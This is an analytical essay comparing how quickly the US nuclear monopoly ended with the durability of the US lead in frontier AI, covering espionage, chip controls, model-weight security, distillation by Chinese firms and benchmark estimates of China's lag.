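# Will a US lead in advanced AI last, or end as quickly as the nuclear monopoly?

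## How the US nuclear monopoly ended, and how far AI resembles it

The US monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years and six weeks. It began on 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project, the US wartime weapons programme, exploded a test device in New Mexico, and ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in Kazakhstan. American companies now build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people in government and the industry disagree about whether that lead will end as quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued in 2024 that the US could keep its lead by guarding its laboratories far more tightly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, and many observers concluded that no lead in AI lasts more than a few months.

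Much of this argument confuses a monopoly with a lead. A country has a monopoly when nobody else has the capability, and a lead when rivals have it too but its own version is better. A lead measured in time is called a lag. The US lost its atomic monopoly in 1949 but kept an atomic lead for years afterwards. In AI, the contest is over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

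### What Americans expected

US officials were guessing how long a nuclear monopoly would last before they had one. In the autumn of 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science for the US government, wrote that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. They concluded that the US should exchange scientific information freely under an international body with inspectors, to head off an arms race. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told Harry Truman in April 1945 that no other nation could catch up for some years, but that the US position could not last because scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

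General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said that spring that the Soviets would need twenty years. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* records three more of his forecasts from the autumn of 1945. In September Groves gave the Soviets three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if they made a major effort, or seven to ten in all at a normal peacetime pace. In October he said five to twenty years. By November his estimate was fifteen to twenty, "more likely the latter", assuming the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. He pointed to their war-ravaged economy and had a low opinion of their engineers.

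Other insiders gave wider estimates. In September 1945, Robert Patterson wrote in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that the "best qualified experts" expected a Soviet bomb in four to twenty years, a range too wide to be much use as a forecast.

The best forecast came from seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that Russian physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power by 1940, that secrecy would fail once project scientists scattered to universities in peacetime, and that a country covering a fifth of the world's land would very probably find uranium. They estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten "to draw even with us", which is roughly the difference between ending a monopoly and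 ending a lead. The Soviet test came four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

Some physicists' predictions were less accurate. In 1946, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted that a Soviet bomb would take five years, which was fairly close. But Gordin also quotes Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, as saying in 1948 that a Soviet bomb might not come before 1970. That same year, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the bomb-design laboratory at Los Alamos, expected that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". He later called this "a bad guess".

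The new Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was responsible for predicting when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and its forecasts became less accurate over time. In October 1946 its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that one could come before 1953. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director, told Truman in July 1948, in the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that mid-1950 was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 most probable. An inter-agency committee repeated those dates in July 1949. William Burr (2009), who edited the declassified papers on the episode, found that CIA analysts were still giving mid-1953 on 20 September 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb three weeks earlier, and a US Air Force weather plane had already collected fallout from the test. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

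### Why the long forecasts failed

The largest single mistake in the forecasts was about uranium. Before the war the metal had little use except as a yellow pigment, so few people had looked for it and most thought it rare. Groves's buying agency had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known supply, and Gordin thinks this explains why the people with the most secret information predicted the longest monopoly.

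The Soviets were short of good uranium ore. Donald Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, notes that the Americans had ore with a uranium content of 50% or more, while the Soviets often worked with 1 or 2%. The Soviets used the poor ore anyway. By 1946 they were mining deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of, and they took more ore from occupied Germany and Czechoslovakia. In a covering note to the July 1949 estimate, a State Department official predicted that the Saxon deposits would run out in about a year, but miners were still working them in 1990.

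Washington did receive evidence that should have corrected the mistake. From late 1946, a spy working as a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons of calcium a month, enough to make perhaps 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. According to Steury, the analysts acknowledged in June 1947 that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but set the inference aside because known Soviet uranium reserves could not support such a project. For the size of those reserves they relied on prewar geological surveys, which they trusted over the spy's reports and shipping manifests.

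The analysts also assumed that the Soviets would follow the American timetable. If the Soviets had only a small pilot reactor in 1947, as the Americans had in December 1942, then January 1950 was the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb. The first Soviet test came four months before that. By 1949 the analysts were also watching the wrong kind of reactor. They had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, one of the two materials that could make a plutonium reactor work, and calculated that a programme relying on it alone could not fuel a bomb before mid-1951. They had not heard even rumours of suitable graphite, the other material. But Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, had told Stalin in 1946 that the project would use graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

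Groves also had little basis for his low opinion of Soviet science. Researchers at RAND, a think tank close to the US Air Force, later reviewed Russian papers from 1939 and 1940 and judged Soviet nuclear physics as advanced as any country's, Time reported. Groves had a better case on industry. Dilapidated factories and the competing needs of civilians did hold the Soviets back more than anything else, and Gordin gives the physicists less credit than their forecasts seem to deserve, since most of them had thought less about factories. But Groves had estimated what the Soviet economy could do under normal circumstances. The long forecasts left out Stalin, who could starve the civilian economy to feed the project, strip plants from Eastern Europe, and send prospectors across Central Asia without having to answer to anyone.

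The forecasters agreed less than they seemed to, because their forecasts were vague. "Five years" could mean five years until a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. People who predicted five years in 1945 were also still predicting five years in 1948.

### What the spies supplied

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis to Britain, came to Los Alamos as a theoretical physicist. He gave Soviet couriers the design of the plutonium bomb, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Theodore Hall, a physicist who was 19 when he first approached the Soviets, separately supplied the same design. Having two accounts mattered because the Soviets worried that American counter-intelligence might have planted a false one, and Soviet scientists had reason to think Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed. Other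 agents passed on methods for enriching uranium and plans of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. About 10,000 pages of technical material reached Moscow. The bomb the Soviets tested in August 1949 was a copy of the American plutonium design.

The theft also made American control of uranium less effective. The simpler Hiroshima design needed a lot of uranium-235, a scarce isotope that the Soviets could extract from their poor ore only slowly and expensively. The stolen design used plutonium, which they could make in a reactor from the same ore, so it gave them a way around the shortage that Groves had worked to create.

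Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history of the Soviet programme, thought they could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of two or three years. Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) leaves open whether they saved any time, given how laboriously they checked everything the spies sent, though the intelligence certainly reduced their uncertainty. These are all historians' judgements, with no model behind them. Some saving is likely, since checking a design seems easier than inventing one. Even on Holloway's figures, perfect security would have given the US a monopoly of six or seven years.

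The CIA also got this wrong. Steury notes that its analysts maintained until at least July 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project. The British had arrested Fuchs that February. The Soviets also had information that didn't come from spies. The US government had published an official technical history of the project in August 1945, and physicists everywhere already knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

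### What the monopoly bought

James Byrnes, Truman's choice for Secretary of State in 1945, hoped that the monopoly would make the Soviets "more manageable", in the Department of Energy historians' phrase. There is little sign that it did. In June 1946 the US presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities and materials. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, describes one common explanation of the plan's failure, which is that the Soviets saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. Soviet leaders also played down the monopoly. In November 1947, nearly two years before the first Soviet test, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, announced that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret".

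Then in June 1948 Stalin cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, blockading US forces there even though only the United States had atomic bombs. Truman sent bombers of the type that had struck Hiroshima to bases in Britain, but the Western powers beat the blockade by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

The bomb counted for so little partly because the US had so few. According to figures the government later declassified, it had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The monopoly never came close to giving the US a decisive advantage, one so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up.

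The US monopoly may have made Stalin more cautious. He turned down Kim Il-Sung's early requests for help in invading South Korea, then agreed in 1950, and Burr counts the Soviet bomb among the things that emboldened him. If he is right, the Korean War might have begun later, or not at all, had spies not saved the Soviet bomb program a year or more. But Stalin had other reasons for confidence by 1950, including the communist victory in China, and it is hard to say how much the bomb mattered.

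The American lead lasted long after the monopoly ended. The Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, when the US had more than a thousand. The Soviet test helped to widen the gap, because it prompted American officials to call for a huge increase in military spending. In 1955 the US had about 2,400 warheads and the Soviets an estimated 200. The Soviet total was still several times what the CIA had predicted in 1948, when it put the most the Soviets could have by 1955 at 20 to 50 bombs.

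The hydrogen bomb gives a second measure of the lead. The US exploded the first two-stage device, in which an atomic explosion sets off fusion in a separate charge, on 1 November 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion on 12 August 1953, and a true two-stage bomb on 22 November 1955. The American lead was therefore nine months or three years, depending on whether the first of these Soviet bombs counts as a hydrogen bomb. In 1945, Franck and colleagues had doubted that a lead of this kind would be worth much, because it would mean more and better bombs but would not protect American cities from a surprise attack.

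### How far AI resembles the bomb

Some of this history applies well to AI. China's government treats AI as a national priority, and anyone who forecasts Chinese progress from what Chinese companies can afford today risks repeating Groves's error about Stalin. Forecasting is also harder now. Gordin points out that Americans in the 1940s had to predict one adversary and one technology whose details they already knew, and nearly all of them failed. Today companies hold the secrets, and forecasters do not agree on what they are forecasting.

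Espionage is another fair parallel, though the motives differ. The atomic spies acted mostly from ideology and risked prison or execution. An employee who sells a company's secrets usually faces lighter penalties, so money would probably tempt more people. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose work Hatz reviews, concludes from the Manhattan Project that even Los Alamos-style security would let the key ideas out fast enough to keep rival teams close behind. His conclusion relies heavily on one case, in which many of the world's best physicists sympathised with the Soviet Union. Still, the key ideas leaked even though fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies.

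The first difference from the nuclear case is that the US has no monopoly on advanced AI. Chinese companies already build models that trail the best American ones by months. If any period of nuclear history is comparable, it is the years after 1949, when the US and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons but the US had more and better ones.

Even that comparison is loose, because building a bomb means crossing a fixed threshold. The device the Soviets tested on 29 August 1949 could destroy a city, and it could still do so after the Americans had built better ones. But an AI model that matches the frontier in January may be well behind it by December. An AI rival can therefore improve very quickly and still stay six months behind for years, and there may never be a single date on which everyone can agree that it has caught up.

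Theft would also work differently. The Soviets had stolen the design of the plutonium bomb by 1945, but they needed four more years to build the reactors and chemical plants to make one. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model that same day. In this respect, an AI lead is much more fragile than the nuclear monopoly was. But to build the next model, the thief would also need algorithmic secrets and people who know how to use them. These secrets are the unpublished methods companies use to train better models or train them more cheaply. Some of the knowledge needed is judgment about which experiments are worth running, which can't be copied from a file.

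Using a model across an economy or an army takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips, so a country that steals a model's weights still needs the chips to use it at that scale. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, and several of the proposals that Hatz surveys borrow directly from the control of nuclear materials. The uranium monopoly slowed the Soviets, but it also made the people who relied on it complacent. Chips may prove a better chokepoint, because uranium turned out to exist in many places once people looked for it, whereas a country cut off from advanced chips has to build one of the world's most difficult industries.

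According to Hatz, the most common objection to the analogy is that AI is a general-purpose technology, used throughout the economy, and that private companies develop much of it. Groves could put the whole project behind fences because the army was its only customer. AI companies, however, have to sell access to their models, and a rival can use that access to put millions of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation.

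## Aschenbrenner's case for securing the lead against theft and copying

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on where AI was heading, in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him that spring. He had earlier sent its board a memo warning that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government from stealing its secrets, though OpenAI denied that this was why he lost his job. The essays predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, by about 2027, and superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, soon afterwards. His case for guarding the laboratories has five premises:

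1. Western laboratories lead by default. They employ much of the best talent, they made all the key breakthroughs of recent years, and they have stopped publishing their methods. If nothing leaked, Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead.
2. Their algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute.
3. Theft would erase the lead. Stolen secrets would let China match American models, and stolen weights would save it the trouble of training one. He worried most about a model that could itself do AI research, because China could run copies of it to build superintelligence.
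4. No company can keep out a determined state without help from its government.
5. A lead of one to two years leaves room to slow down at a dangerous moment, for instance to spend six months checking that a new system is under control. A lead of one to two months leaves no room at all.

The figure in the second premise follows from Aschenbrenner's estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes about two years of withheld progress, and a hundredfold advantage takes about four. To gain such a lead, American laboratories would have to keep nearly everything they learned secret for years, and Chinese researchers would have to rediscover almost none of it. Aschenbrenner wrote at length about secrecy but very little about rediscovery.

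A version of the idea soon reached Congress. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises lawmakers, recommended that they fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. Those measures might speed up American laboratories but would do little to protect them from theft.

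### What thieves have taken so far

Aschenbrenner's main example of theft was Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom US authorities arrested in March 2024. Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Prosecutors counted 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The documents described Google's specialised chips and how it combines them into supercomputers for training models. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking a model's weights.

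Probably none of this helped a rival. Prosecutors said the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer at the startup he had founded in China. His lawyer said he never used, transferred or tried to sell them, and no chip or model is publicly known to have been built from them. In August the judge threw out seven convictions for economic espionage but let seven for theft of trade secrets stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026) and is appealing.

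Ding's case is poor evidence that Chinese spies are stealing from American laboratories on a large scale, but much better evidence that they could. He copied files from Google for about a year, even though Aschenbrenner thought it had the best security of any AI laboratory. Google locked him out only after learning that he had pitched his startup to investors in China, which a professional spy would not have done.

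An earlier break-in at OpenAI yielded less. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that in early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, but apparently no algorithms or training data. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual.

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. In February 2026 Google said it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced hacking groups, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026). In the best-known leak, which involved no spies, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta had started sharing them with approved researchers. The lack of confirmed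 thefts is only mildly reassuring, since a state that had stolen weights would keep quiet about it, and the British took years to catch the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs.

Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's guess that China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code, but Chinese companies' behaviour since then makes this hard to believe. American companies accuse them of using tens of thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from American models, and a company that already had the models' weights would have little reason to do that. Chinese intelligence might, however, have the weights and not be sharing them.

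Theft might also do less damage than Aschenbrenner thought. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors have China steal the weights of the best American model in early 2027. China still stays months behind, because it has far fewer chips to run copies of the stolen model as AI researchers. This forecast differs from Aschenbrenner's much more about compute than about espionage. He wrote that after such a theft "any lead the US had would vanish", and he thought that China could find enough chips and "outbuild the US" on power plants and data centres.

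### How hard it would be to keep a state out

A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights provides the usual standard for laboratory security. It defines five levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
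| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's fifth level covers attacks by something like a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. RAND judged that nobody could yet defend a model against such an operation, and that a defence would probably require help from national security agencies. This supports Aschenbrenner's fourth premise. He also cited a security expert who thought that China could probably steal AGI weights even after a private crash programme to improve security, if it made the theft its first priority.

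In 2024, Google DeepMind rated its own security at the bottom of a scale modelled on RAND's. Laboratories have since improved their security. The protections that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 were meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, which is roughly RAND's third level, but explicitly excluded states that target the company specifically. By June 2026, American companies had invested heavily in cybersecurity and in catching insiders, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Their security is still some way short of RAND's fifth level.

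Aschenbrenner wanted data centres disconnected from the internet and guarded like military bases, with researchers working in sealed offices, undergoing constant vetting and having less freedom to quit. He admitted that the government's own security was imperfect, since hackers had once stolen 22 million of its security-clearance files. He also accepted that security would slow research down, but argued that it was better to work at 90% of full speed and keep the lead than to lose it because everything had leaked. That comparison assumes that everything would leak without the extra measures. Losing 10% of a year's progress would set research back about five weeks, which is a small part of a two-year lead but a large part of a six-month one.

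Aschenbrenner thought AI labs could protect their secrets because perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed out that trading firms keep their secrets even though an employee could give away their edge in an hour's conversation. But trading firms don't have to sell the public access to their strategies, as AI labs do with their models.

### Whether the breakthroughs leaked

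In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, and enough time has now passed to check this forecast. He named reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, as a likely candidate for one of these breakthroughs.

The knowledge reached China sooner than Aschenbrenner expected. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and kept the details secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 and published its training method. There is no public evidence that anyone stole the method, and DeepSeek seems to have developed R1 independently, helped by knowing that the approach worked. Every competitor learned that from OpenAI's announcement, much as physicists learned from Hiroshima that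 a bomb would work. DeepSeek had already published the learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out.

Hiring is another way for methods to spread without theft. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed job offers to nearly everyone credited on Google's paper about its Gemini model.

Aschenbrenner was right that the secrets wouldn't last but, as far as the public record shows, wrong about how they would get out. That matters for policy because guards and vetting can't stop a competitor from having the same idea. The question is hard to settle conclusively, because China would be only months behind whether spies were stealing everything or the secrets had never been worth ten times the compute.

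### Copying a model by asking it questions

Aschenbrenner wanted to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets. Distillation, the form of copying that American companies now complain about most, requires stealing neither. A developer picks the skills it wants its model to have, such as writing software, and asks a stronger model, called the teacher, many questions about them. The developer keeps the good answers and, where it can get them, the reasoning steps behind them, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce them.

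Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this on a small scale in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). CNAS says developers can also use American models to clean their training data and to grade the student's attempts at hard problems. Grading may matter most in the long run, because a student that learns from grades can find solutions its teacher never gave it.

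Distillation gives the student model skill at the kinds of task that the questions covered. The student's developer gets no chips or training software, and still needs a strong base model that can learn from the answers. It also has to wait until the teacher exists, so distillation is a good way to stay close behind the leader but a poor way to get ahead.

OpenAI said in January 2025, days after R1 came out, that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers had noticed people allegedly tied to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. DeepSeek's researchers denied copying. They told the referees of their R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples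 written by OpenAI's models, although the web pages in its base model's training data included some AI-written text.

Anthropic's accusations are much larger. In February and June 2026, it accused four Chinese firms of conducting at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP, another Washington think tank, reports these totals in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* and notes that nobody has independently verified them. Anthropic traced more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

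CNAS compares these volumes with what DeepSeek needed for R1. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on a set of worked examples containing an estimated 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of the total would be larger by "orders of magnitude", but a third is only about 8 to 21 times as much. The exchanges were also split very unevenly. By the same conversion, DeepSeek's share is 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's own set. Anthropic's figures are therefore much stronger evidence against MiniMax and Alibaba than against DeepSeek.

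The US government has sided with the companies. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese firms of distillation, the four Anthropic had accused plus StepFun and Z.AI, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the "core" of these firms' development strategy.

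China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique and that American firms distil Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese scholars had made a longer case that May in Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). They point out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained well-known models on output from OpenAI's models, and that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor example is weak, because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to build on. The scholars argue more convincingly that distillation can't account for inventions such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long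 texts. A model's answers don't reveal how to build such a mechanism.

Sources disagree about how much the copying has helped. A US official told Reuters (in the article AsiaOne carried) that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers and judged distillation important but not decisive.

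Benchmark scores can't show how much distillation has helped Chinese models. These models come closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles. That could be because their developers trained them on American models' answers, from which science and coding skills may be easier to extract, but it could equally be because companies with limited money focused on skills that customers pay for. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

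SCSP compares American and Chinese models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The earliest copying campaign that US agencies have identified dates from late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the large documented campaigns, though earlier copying may have gone unnoticed.

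Aschenbrenner's guarded data centres would not stop distillation. American companies hide their models' reasoning steps and ban suspicious accounts, but Chinese developers can buy access through resellers. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Cloud companies that sell the same models often promise not to show customers' questions to the developer, so each company sees only part of a distillation campaign. The surest defence would be to keep the best models off the market, but American companies would then lose revenue that helps pay for the next ones.

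### The open-source objection

Some people think closing models is futile and favour open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in July 2024 that closing American models to keep them from China "will not work". He wrote that a model fits on a thumb drive, that America's adversaries are great at espionage, and that most technology companies are far from being able to stop them. He argued that a few big companies and foreign spies would end up with the closed models, while startups and universities would not have access.

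Zuckerberg's view of laboratory security was almost the same as Aschenbrenner's, although Meta was giving its models away at the time and stood to gain if others built on them. Aschenbrenner concluded that the government should help fix security, while Zuckerberg thought the US should rely on innovating faster in the open.

Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. After the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, its staff used a Chinese open-weight model to help with their defence, according to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*. If the US retreated from open models, it would leave more of that field to China. But a company that publishes its weights gives them to every rival immediately, whereas no one has shown that a closed frontier model's weights have reached China. If a lead of a few months is worth having, that is a good reason to keep the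 strongest models closed, even if the methods behind them spread anyway.

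## How far behind China is, and whether chip controls widen the gap

Before January 2025, many people thought China was years behind in AI, with estimates as high as five years, according to the German broadcaster DW. On 20 January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published its weights. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on standard maths and coding tests, and it cost far less to use. A week later, investors panicked, and American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion of that in one day.

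Much of the panic was about DeepSeek's report that the final training run for V3, the base model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million in chip time. That figure left out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips, but many people took it as the full price of catching up with America. If frontier models were that cheap, American companies' spending would give them little protection and restricting China's access to chips would seem pointless.

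Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied within days that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs. He wanted tighter chip controls, which would benefit Anthropic because it competes with cheap Chinese models. In March 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese company 01.AI, said that a gap of six to nine months had shrunk to about three in some core technologies. His company was by then selling services built on DeepSeek's models. That June David Sacks of the White House, himself a technology investor, put the gap at three to six months while arguing that strict export rules would hand foreign markets to China.

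### Why the measurements disagree

People disagree partly because they define catching up differently. Epoch AI's index gives each model a single score. For each day since 2023, Epoch calculates how long ago the best American model was at the level of the best Chinese one, treating scores within one point as equal. In data through December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat until May 2024.

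A few rows from Epoch's table show how much depends on the definition.

| Model | Developer's country | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | March 2025 | 144.03 |
| o3 | US | April 2025 | 146.76 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | China | July 2025 | 145.26 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 145.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | November 2025 | 153.99 |

The table supports a lag of three months or of more than eight, depending on how the lag is measured. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on 25 July, reached a level that American models had first passed a little over three months earlier, with o3 on 16 April. Counting from the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had held the top American score until o3 came out, gives four months, the shortest lag Epoch reports. But by mid-December, eight months after o3 came out, no Chinese model in the table had matched o3 itself.

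The difference between those answers comes from a gap of 1.5 points, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's range for the Qwen model is about 142 to 148, so it might already have been as good as o3. When Epoch recalculated its scores in 2026, DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, moved to within a point of o3, which counts as a match under the one-point rule.

The lag also looks shorter just after a big Chinese release than five months later. Between July and December 2025, the best Chinese score on Epoch's index barely moved, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. The American lead on the index grew from about 3 points when R1 came out to almost 9 at the end of 2025, even though R1 had convinced many people that China was catching up.

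Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. It used a generous standard, refitting its index many times on randomly resampled test results and counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. The average lag was six months when an open model had to have a higher score outright.

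The longest recent estimate of the gap comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, then eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek had estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 matched American models released about two months earlier.

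CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much as examiners do when students take different tests. V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 has an even chance.

V4 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on public maths tests, scoring 97% against 100% on one of them. It did much worse on tests whose questions are not public, scoring 46% against 79% on a set of abstract puzzles and 44% against 78% on rewriting programs in a different programming language. Developers can tune their models to public tests, sometimes without meaning to, and CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw any results. A lag of eight months is therefore more believable than one of two months. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce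 Department, which also runs the chip controls, and it gave hacking as much weight as maths. A company that cared less about hacking would estimate a shorter lag.

All these figures cover only released models. Epoch warns that leading American companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so public tests probably understate the American lead.

### Percentages that mean very little

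Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the American lead at 2.7%, based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464. Arena's points work like chess ratings. A model that leads by *d* points has an expected share of wins of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is about 56% for a 39-point lead.

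Dividing 39 by 1,464 gives 2.7%, but that percentage depends on where the rating scale starts, which is arbitrary. If Arena had set all its ratings 1,000 points lower, the gap would have been 8.4%, even though voters would have preferred the American model just as often. The 56% is meaningful, but it measures which answers visitors like, and many of their questions are too easy to separate the best models.

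Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. A small percentage gap can still mean a long lag, even on a test with a true zero, because scores bunch together once models can answer most of the questions.

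### Whether Kimi K3 closed the gap

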